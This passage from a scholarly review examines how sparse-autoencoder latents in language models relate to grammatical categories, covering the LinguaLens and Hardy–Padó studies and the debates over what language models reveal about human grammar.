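In *LinguaLens*, Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) started from a list of 145 phenomena in linguistics textbooks, 99 English and 46 Chinese, instead of trying to explain one unexpected latent. The list covers word forms, syntax, meaning and language use. For each phenomenon, they made 50 pairs of sentences that differ as little as possible, such as "My grandmother was a nurse" and "My grandmother worked as a nurse" for "be" as a linking verb. They then searched feature dictionaries covering all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

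They scored each latent by two probabilities. Sufficiency (PS) is the probability that the latent is on in the sentence with the phenomenon, given that it is off in the partner sentence. Necessity (PN) is the probability that it is off in the partner, given that it is on in the sentence with the phenomenon. The combined score is

FRC = 2 · PS · PN / (PS + PN)

Suppose we test a latent on 50 pairs of sentences, where only one sentence in each pair has the phenomenon. The latent is on only in that sentence in 38 pairs, in both sentences in 4, in neither in 6, and only in the other sentence in 2. PS is then 38/44, or 0.86, PN is 38/42, or 0.90, and FRC is 0.88.

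GPT-4o examined the ten best latents for each phenomenon and kept those whose activations seemed to fit. In four representative layers, the average scores of the selected latents were:

| Area | English FRC | Chinese FRC |
|---|---|---|
| Word forms | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Syntax | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Meaning | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Language use | 0.79 | 0.70 |

These scores are high, but they belong to the best latents from very large dictionaries, and the latents were chosen and scored on the same sentences.

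Jing and colleagues ran a stricter check on three phenomena. A latent for past tense fired on all 80 past-tense sentences and on none of the sentences with words ending in "-er", "-ing", "-less" or "-ness". One for intransitive verbs fired on 74 of 80 sentences with such verbs and on none with transitive, ditransitive, linking or modal verbs. These results are better evidence than the averages that the latents are specific. The list also includes clefts and resultatives, but they report no comparable check for these, so a "cleft" latent might respond only to "it was".

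Three linguists reviewed 290 candidate latents and agreed with GPT-4o on 279, which supports using GPT-4o in place of human reviewers. But the reviewers judged whether a latent fitted the phenomenon on the list, not whether another category would fit it better. This kind of search cannot reveal a category missing from the list. The list also has separate entries for transitive verbs and direct objects, which nearly always occur together, so the same latent could count as a success for both.

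The interventions were much less successful. Jing and colleagues raised latents to 10 or set them to zero, then used GPT-4o to judge whether the phenomenon had become more or less prominent in the model's writing. Random latents served as controls.

| Phenomenon | More prominent when raised: chosen / random latents | Less prominent when removed: chosen / random latents |
|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 12% / 4% | 48% / 44% |
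| Linking verbs | 52% / 24% | 48% / 40% |
| Causality | 32% / 20% | 40% / 36% |
| Simile | 72% / 52% | 48% / 52% |
| Politeness | 60% / 32% | 44% / 20% |

The paper describes clear causal effects for six phenomena, although its table lists five. Removing latents clearly beat the control only for politeness, and it did worse than the control for similes. With 50 trials per phenomenon, a four-point difference could easily arise by chance. Raising the past-tense latent also made the text incoherent, so its effect may be weak evidence of how the model normally processes text.

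Jing and colleagues suggest that when one latent is removed, others compensate. But when they removed up to four related latents in one layer, the effect barely grew relative to the control. Latents in other layers may still compensate, and some of the removed latents may correlate with the phenomenon without doing much to produce it.

### Searching for a mark of ungrammaticality

Hardy and Padó (2026) set a more demanding standard in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* They looked for latents that both fire on ungrammatical sentences and lower those sentences' probability. They used sentence pairs from the BLiMP test set, where one sentence in each pair is grammatical and the other breaks a rule. The pairs cover 13 phenomena, including agreement, filler-gap sentences, irregular forms and words such as "any". They tested GPT-2 small, three Gemma 3 models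 and two Qwen3.5 models.

They ranked latents by a sensitivity score, the average difference between a latent's value in the ungrammatical and the grammatical sentence:

Φⱼ = (1 / (N·T)) Σᵢ Σₜ (z_bad − z_good)

Here N is the number of pairs, T the number of tokens in a sentence, and z the value of latent j at token t of pair i. They set the highest-ranked latents to zero and compared the effect with that of removing equally many random latents. A phenomenon passed only if three conditions held in the same layer:

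1. Ungrammatical sentences become more probable, and more so than with random latents.
2. The log probability of grammatical sentences changes by less than 0.05 on average and does not differ significantly from the result with random latents.
3. The effect favours ungrammatical sentences over grammatical ones, again more than with random latents.

Most phenomena met the first condition, but few met the second or third. In GPT-2, only one phenomenon met all three with statistically significant results, and none did in the other five models. The models still preferred the grammatical sentence in 74% to 80% of pairs.

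The GPT-2 results suggest that the conditions were partly responsible. The table gives average changes in log probability after Hardy and Padó removed 15 latents. For each phenomenon, they used the layer where it met the most conditions. No phenomenon met all three conditions at its chosen layer.

| Phenomenon | Change for ungrammatical sentences | Change for grammatical sentences | Ungrammatical minus grammatical, after removal | Third condition |
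|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | +0.26 | +0.23 | −0.12 | fails |
| Determiner-noun agreement | +0.19 | +0.05 | −0.52 | fails |
| Filler-gap sentences | +0.59 | +0.20 | +0.31 | passes |
| "Any" and similar words | +0.25 | +0.17 | +3.90 | passes |
| Irregular forms | +0.08 | +0.02 | +0.75 | passes |

Determiner-noun agreement fails the third condition even though removal affected ungrammatical sentences four times as much as grammatical ones. It fails because the formula compares the two sentences' probabilities after removal rather than the changes in them. A phenomenon can pass only if the model assigns the ungrammatical sentences a higher probability on average after removal. For "any", the ungrammatical sentences were already more probable when random latents were removed (+3.82), and removing the chosen latents increased the difference very little. If we compare the changes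 instead, removal affected ungrammatical sentences more favourably than grammatical ones in 12 of the 13 phenomena.

The second condition can also reject a good result. For irregular forms, removing the chosen latents changed the grammatical sentences by 0.016 on average, while removing random latents changed them by 0.029. The phenomenon failed because this difference was significant, even though the chosen latents did less damage. But grammatical sentences changed by more than 0.05 for most phenomena, so a better formula would not make the overall result a success. Removing only the top latent did not solve the problem either.

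Hardy and Padó offer three explanations. The sensitivity score may have picked the wrong latents, the dictionaries may have absorbed the right ones into others, or the information may be spread over several layers. The first is plausible because the score sums differences over the whole sentence. A latent that rises by 1 at each of six tokens after an error outranks one that rises by 5 only at the wrong word, even though the second marks the error more precisely. The score therefore favours latents that track the general quality of a text.

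### Whether "ungrammatical" is a category at all

None of the three explanations involves a fault in the category itself. Hardy and Padó adopt a framework from Hu and colleagues in which a sentence's probability depends on its message and on a binary variable, grammaticality. This framework can be useful for analysing probabilities even if the model has no latent for grammaticality.

A model trained to predict words can make errors improbable without detecting them. After "the keys", latents that promote plural verbs make "is" unlikely. A filler without a gap is improbable for a different reason, because the filler makes an object after the verb unlikely. The two errors need not share any representation beyond the low probability of a word.

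The two linguistic theories do not predict such a latent either, so both are compatible with the negative result. In generative grammar, a sentence is ungrammatical if the rules do not produce it, and the rules need no category of violations. On Goldberg's account, "the afraid boy" sounds wrong because there is a more conventional phrase, which has little to do with what is wrong with "the keys is".

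One reason to expect something similar is that a text with one mistake is likely to contain more, so a latent for careless or non-native writing would improve prediction. But that latent would represent the kind of text, so removing it could easily affect grammatical sentences too. The broad effects that Hardy and Padó found would be consistent with this.

A control could show whether their method can find a category that is there. Solinsky and Pakhomov's plural latents affect the choice of verb in Gemma and Llama, so the same ranking and three conditions, adapted to plural and singular subjects, should find them. If the method missed those latents, its failure to find a mark of ungrammaticality would be weak evidence that none exists. The conditions could also be applied to the latents from *LinguaLens*. Removing a past-tense latent, for example, should make past-tense verbs less likely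 where they are expected and leave other sentences nearly unchanged.

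## What a mismatch can show about human language

If researchers ruled out all faults in the dictionary, the measurement and the annotation scheme, and a language model still wrote fluent English without a general category of adjectives, linguists would want to know whether English speakers have one. The answer depends on what a language model can be evidence of, and linguists disagree sharply about that.

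### Models as theories of language

Piantadosi (2024) gives the boldest answer in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*. He holds that language models "implement genuine theories of language", that machine learning has bypassed Chomsky's entire framework, including the structures and principles its proponents claim to have discovered, and that the models undermine virtually every strong claim generative linguists have made for innateness. On his view, a fluent model that had no category for adjectives would be a successful theory of English that does without one.

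*Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), a commentary that takes a similar view, objects to grading models by how well they fit one theory of grammar and calls the practice "self-serving and unscientific". The same objection would apply to counting a latent as wrong only because it departs from UD.

Marco Baroni made a more limited proposal in *On the Proper Role of Linguistically-Oriented Deep Net Analysis in Linguistic Theorizing* (2022). He suggested treating networks as theories that predict which sentences people will accept, and using them alongside symbolic theories. This requires a way to infer acceptability from a model's probabilities. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, point out that GPT-2 assigns "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and "The ancient crustaceans expired" about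 2⁻⁵⁵. The ungrammatical string is about 64 times as likely because its words are more common. Researchers avoid most of this problem by comparing sentences that differ in one respect, such as "the keys to the cabinet are" and "the keys to the cabinet is".

Good predictions would still not settle a question about categories, because two models might give nearly the same probabilities to every sentence even if one has a single representation of the plural and the other has several. If each model is a theory of English, the two are rival theories that make nearly the same predictions. To choose between them as accounts of human speakers, researchers would need evidence about those speakers.

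### Are models irrelevant to human language?

Critics allied with Chomsky reject the use of language models to study human language. Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are not about natural language*, call the models "useless for linguistics". They argue that the human mind builds hierarchical structures that determine meaning, while a language model calculates probabilities over strings of words. They also say that children need little input and pass through stages with structures absent from adult speech, and that models can learn languages no human could.

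The first objection relies on a weak inference from how a model learns to what it can represent. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, a reply to their critics, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) compare it to concluding that people can represent only sounds because they learn language from sounds. A grammar can also be both probabilistic and hierarchical, like the grammar of the artificial language that Hindupur and colleagues used. Futrell and Mahowald also describe a more direct test, in which Ahuja and colleagues trained models on English-like text where the subject always stood next to its verb. The models still preferred "the key to the cabinets is" to "the key to the cabinets are", although agreement with the nearest noun would have fitted the training text equally well.

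The dispute over impossible languages is harder to settle. Kallini and colleagues, who included Futrell and Mahowald, trained models with GPT-2's architecture on English and on altered versions of it. One version shuffled the words by a fixed rule, and another placed an agreement marker exactly four tokens from the verb. The models learned real English faster. Bolhuis and colleagues reply that the largest difference came from random shuffling, which leaves no language to learn, and that other experiments found no difference between English and reversed English. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) concludes that models lack human-like innate biases, but *Anything Goes?* (2025) cites the results for English and similar ones for Japanese as some evidence against that conclusion.

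Both sides also cite the same experiment on people. Musso and colleagues taught German speakers real Italian rules and invented ones that no human language follows. Bolhuis and colleagues emphasise that a brain network involving Broca's area responded differently to the impossible rules, while Futrell and Mahowald emphasise that the participants learned those rules about as quickly and accurately as the real ones. Both findings can be true, since people may learn an impossible rule without using their usual language processing. If so, we can infer little about how a model learned real English from its success with an impossible rule, because the model too might process the rule differently from English.

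The difference in data matters more when the mismatch is over categories. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) observe in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* that people learn language from several orders of magnitude less data than models do. A model trained on a million uses of "afraid" can learn where the word appears independently of other adjectives, while a child who has heard it thirty times may have to rely on how similar words behave. Categories tied to single words in a large model could therefore result from the amount of training data, and researchers should check whether they also appear in models trained on about as much language as a child hears.

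Gabe Dupre raised a different difficulty in *(What) Can Deep Learning Contribute to Theoretical Linguistics?* (2021). Linguistic theories describe competence, meaning what speakers know about their language, while networks learn from performance, meaning what speakers say and write. Dupre argued that the two can differ to any degree, so a good model of performance need not reveal anything about competence. Futrell and Mahowald answer a related objection by noting that linguists also have only performance data from people, including their judgements of sentences, and infer competence from it. They see no reason why researchers could not infer a network's competence from its behaviour in the same way. This is a good defence of studying a network's competence, but it does not show that this competence matches a speaker's.

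### When a model lacks the category

If a model performs a task well without category C, then C is not necessary for that task. This matters because linguists have often argued that speakers must have a category, since nothing else could explain what they do. But people may still have the category even though a different system can do the task without it.

Futrell and Mahowald illustrate this with c-command, a relation between positions in a sentence tree. Roughly, an element c-commands its sister in the tree and everything inside that sister. In "Mary's brother likes himself", "Mary's brother" c-commands "himself" but "Mary" does not, which is why "himself" refers to the brother. They imagine searching a model for this relation and not finding it. The search may have used the wrong method, people may rely on c-command while models do without it, or neither may need it.

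How far the result should change our view of people depends on whether models and people tend to solve the problem in the same way. Let H be the hypothesis that people have the category, and A the finding that a successful model lacks it. By Bayes' rule, the odds on H change by the factor

P(A | H) / P(A | not H)

If the model's solution is independent of the human one, this factor is 1 and the finding does not change the odds. If instead models would lack the category 20% of the time if people had it and 60% of the time if people did not, the factor is 1/3, and someone who began with odds of 3 to 1 in favour of the category should end with even odds.

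Futrell and Mahowald expect some convergence because of Cao and Yamins's contravariance principle, which holds that a hard problem with many constraints has few solutions, so different systems are likely to find similar ones. For example, artificial networks for recognising objects developed edge detectors like those in the visual cortex. The computational linguist Philip Resnik doubts that the principle applies to language, because language divides into distinct subproblems. He warns that different systems can solve the same problem differently, as sharks find prey by sensing electric fields and dolphins by echolocation. Futrell and Mahowald reply that psycholinguists have exaggerated this division and that dolphin scientists could still learn a great deal from sharks.

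They may both be right about different categories. English has only a few dozen determiners, so a learner could handle them with a general category, a list of words or several small groups. A model without a determiner category would therefore be weak evidence about whether people have one. Connecting a filler to a gap several clauses away is much harder. If several kinds of network did it without any shared mechanism, linguists would have more reason to doubt that people need one.

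### When a model has the category

If instead a model does represent C after training only on text, then a learner without a built-in grammar can acquire C from text. For example, Futrell and Mahowald imagine a neuron that is positive exactly when one word c-commands another. They acknowledge that no real experiment would be so clean, but such a neuron would be strong evidence that the relation is useful for processing English and can be learned with little built-in knowledge of language.

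The finding would remove one argument that c-command is innate, namely that nobody could learn the relation otherwise. It would not show that children learn it the way a model does, because they might be born with a bias towards it that a model lacks and makes up for with more data.

Even that conclusion requires a category that comes from the model. A probe does not meet this requirement, because its categories come from the labels used to train it. Futrell and Mahowald also warn that an interpretability method with too much freedom can find structure that is not there. A category that appears in a trained model, is absent from an untrained copy and affects the output for new words would be much better evidence.

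### Support for graded, usage-based grammar

Futrell and Mahowald think the success of language models favours usage-based theories. These theories were hard to test because nobody could make them precise enough to produce or process sentences. Language models now provide a working example of learning from usage with graded representations. For instance, a model can represent "green tea" as partly a stored phrase and partly a combination of two words.

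Weissweiler and colleagues, including Goldberg, suggest that language models' failures to follow strict rules "may be a feature rather than a bug", because people do not follow strict rules either. They add, citing Goldberg's 2024 work among others, that no purely symbolic system can match the models' ability to write coherent, natural text.

Critics had long argued that learning from the distribution of words could never produce hierarchical structure. The evidence from language models on agreement and filler-gap sentences counts heavily against that claim, but it does not show that the models succeed *because* their categories are graded. Futrell and Mahowald agree with a commentator, McCoy, that models may have learned the formal structures of generative grammar, and say this would be a "striking victory for generativism". They argue that, because of where the models came from, a researcher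 who worked on neural networks in the 1980s could claim them as a vindication, whereas a generative linguist would first have to find generative structures inside them.

For grammatical categories, their main example is a study of BERT by Papadimitriou and colleagues. A classifier that separated subjects from objects was more confident about the subjects of active verbs with an object, such as "the dog" in "the dog chased the cat", than about those of passive verbs or verbs without an object. Linguists outside the generative tradition have described subjects as graded in this way for decades. But the subjects of passive verbs usually undergo the action, which makes them less typical in meaning, and a classifier may use meaning as well as grammar. Differences in confidence, like ratings of odd numbers, are therefore compatible with a sharp category.

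Other commentators question whether the models are usage-based at all. Bunzeck and colleagues argue that usage involves people interacting for a purpose, which training on text leaves out. Futrell and Mahowald are sympathetic to this argument and expect that models trained through interaction will be better examples of usage-based models.

### Real categories without a matching part

Futrell and Mahowald think a category can be real without matching a component of the model. They borrow the idea of a real pattern from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett imagined aliens who could predict from physics alone that a collection of atoms would move towards a coffee shop. Their prediction might be perfect, but they would miss the simple explanation that a person wants coffee. On this view, the want is real because it allows simple and general predictions, whether or not any one part of the brain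 corresponds to it.

Futrell and Mahowald apply this to "grammatical subject". The circuits that make a model's verbs agree may correspond only roughly to the linguist's category, but a description of the model's behaviour without that category would be far longer. By the same reasoning, "singular" could still be the best description of the nouns that take "is", even if Solinsky and Pakhomov are right that their models represent the singular only as the absence of the plural.

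This is a sensible reason not to abandon a category just because no latent matches it. It also makes categories harder to test, since a linguist can defend almost any label as a pattern at a higher level. That defence is convincing only if the label predicts behaviour better than the alternatives. If a set of narrower categories made better predictions for new words without adding much complexity, we would have more reason to think that those were the real patterns, in models and in people.

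### Latents as parts of meaning

In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) draws a more cautious conclusion from latents. He sets aside Piantadosi's inference from the models' success to the truth about language, and asks only what picture of meaning the models suggest. He asks whether latents could be the basic parts of word meanings, so that the meaning of "king" would combine "royal", "masculine" and "leader".

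Grindrod uses an analogy to argue that latents need not be parts of a word's meaning just because an autoencoder adds them together to rebuild each activation. If every English word were printed on its own sheet of paper and each sheet were cut into ten strips, some strips would be identical and could be used to rebuild several words, but nobody would think they were parts of the words' meanings. The argument applies equally to grammar. A latent that helps to rebuild the activations of many nouns need not be part of what makes them nouns.

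The latents Grindrod examined don't look much like basic parts of meaning. In a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, four latents contribute noticeably to "growing": one for forms of "grow", one for words ending in "-ing", one apparently linked to the first person, and one for verbs involving the body. The "grow" latent carries most of the meaning by itself. Grindrod chose this example, which comes from a single-layer model, because it was unusually clean. He also notes that some dictionaries have up to 34 million latents, far more than there are words, so little constrains them to a small set of basic meanings.

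Grindrod therefore puts latents on the same level as words, not beneath them. In his view, both belong to a network in which each item gets its meaning from its similarity to the others. This position is called holism. A network needs separate items, but a latent is a direction in a continuous space, and there are infinitely many directions between any two. Grindrod replies that we do not expect a meaningful unit halfway between "salt" and "air conditioning".

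That reply is plausible for topics but much less plausible for grammar. We might well expect "worth" to fall halfway between adjectives and prepositions, and Swedish *började* ("began") lies between auxiliaries and main verbs. Grindrod accepts that some meanings, such as that of "tall", are continuous. If grammatical categories are also continuous, a network of separate items would leave out exactly what usage-based linguists want to describe.

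### What speakers do with "afraid" and "ablim"

Evidence about speakers has to come from speakers, and Jeremy Boyd and Adele Goldberg provided some in *Learning What Not to Say* (2011), a study of adjectives that cannot normally stand before a noun. They showed adults pairs of animals labelled with adjectives and asked which animal had moved. With familiar adjectives such as "asleep", the adults preferred "the fox that's asleep" to "the asleep fox". They showed the same preference, but more weakly, with invented adjectives such as "ablim".

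In a second experiment, participants first encountered some of the invented words in phrases like "the hamster that's ablim". Afterwards they avoided putting these words before nouns, and did the same with other invented words of the same kind that they had not met in such phrases. A third experiment tested whether position alone was responsible by presenting the words together with "proud of itself", which cannot precede a noun anyway. This time participants did not infer a restriction on "ablim", as if they recognised that the other phrase explained the word order.

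Given these results, people seem to use a group that is narrower than the traditional class of adjectives and broader than a single word, as usage-based linguists would expect. They would have no reason to extend the restriction to new words if they stored it separately for each word, or to treat "ablim" differently from other invented adjectives if their only relevant category was "adjective". A generative linguist could still describe the group as a subclass of adjectives with its own grammatical feature, so the experiments do not show that speakers lack the broad class.

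They also show what would connect a latent to human grammar. If a model had the latent imagined earlier for "afraid", "asleep" and "awake", researchers could give the model the same phrases as Boyd and Goldberg's participants. They could then check whether the latent starts to fire on "ablim" and whether it stays off when "proud of itself" explains the word's position. If it did both, and also affected where the model put the word, the model would resemble the speakers in more than the list of words it groups together. But the participants were adults who already knew many such adjectives, so testing children would better show how the group first develops.

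Human evidence can also change the standard by which researchers judge a model. Weissweiler and colleagues cite a study by Dąbrowska, who found that the particular words in a sentence affected non-linguists' judgements more than linguists'. The sentences had long-distance dependencies, such as questions in which the gap is far from the question word. A model whose filler-gap mechanism varies with vocabulary may therefore be closer to ordinary speakers than to linguists.

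### Labels made for comparing languages

Linguists use some labels to compare languages, without claiming anything about speakers. Martin Haspelmath's *Comparative Concepts and Descriptive Categories in Crosslinguistic Studies* (2010) distinguishes descriptive categories from comparative concepts. A descriptive category belongs to one language, and linguists justify it by how words behave in that language. A comparative concept is a definition that linguists create to compare languages. It has to apply in the same way to every language, but speakers need not have anything like it in their minds.

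A linguist might define an adjective as a word for a property that can narrow down what a noun refers to. "Happy" meets this definition. English grammars also call "mere" an adjective, but it does not meet the definition, because "a mere boy" does not pick out one boy from among others. The definition is useful for asking how languages express properties, and it should be judged by how well it serves that purpose. If a model had no matching latent, the definition would be a poor standard for judging that model, but this would not refute the definition.

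UD mixes the two kinds. One way to separate them is to ask what justifies each decision:

| Decision in UD | Justification | What a mismatch in a model could count against |
|---|---|---|
| "Animal" is the root of "the cat is an animal" | keeps trees similar in languages that leave out "is" | the tree as a yardstick for English models |
| "Noun" and "verb" are labels for every language | words for things and actions are typical members everywhere | the labels as a yardstick; a claim about speakers needs further evidence |
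| "Dogs" is Number=Plur | "dogs are" and "dogs is" differ in English | the description of English, if the label also fails to predict behaviour |
| English "my" is a pronoun and French *mon* a determiner | inflection in each language | the description of each language |
| "The healthy" contains an adjective | the tree already shows the word's role | nothing about grammar; the label avoids repeating information |

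The treatment of "is" comes closest to a pure comparative concept. The determiner label does not qualify, because a comparative concept needs one definition for all languages and UD allows different tests for different languages. If UD defined determiners by meaning and position alone, "my" and *mon* would receive the same label. That would improve comparisons between English and French but discard a difference in how the two words inflect.

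De Marneffe and colleagues defend UD as a theory as well as a practical scheme, so they could not dismiss every mismatch by saying that the labels are only for comparison. The distinction also limits what a match can prove. A latent that fired on words for properties in all 23 languages that Brinkmann and colleagues studied would fit the comparative definition of an adjective very well. But it might represent only the meaning "property", and English, Turkish and Japanese could still have quite different word classes.
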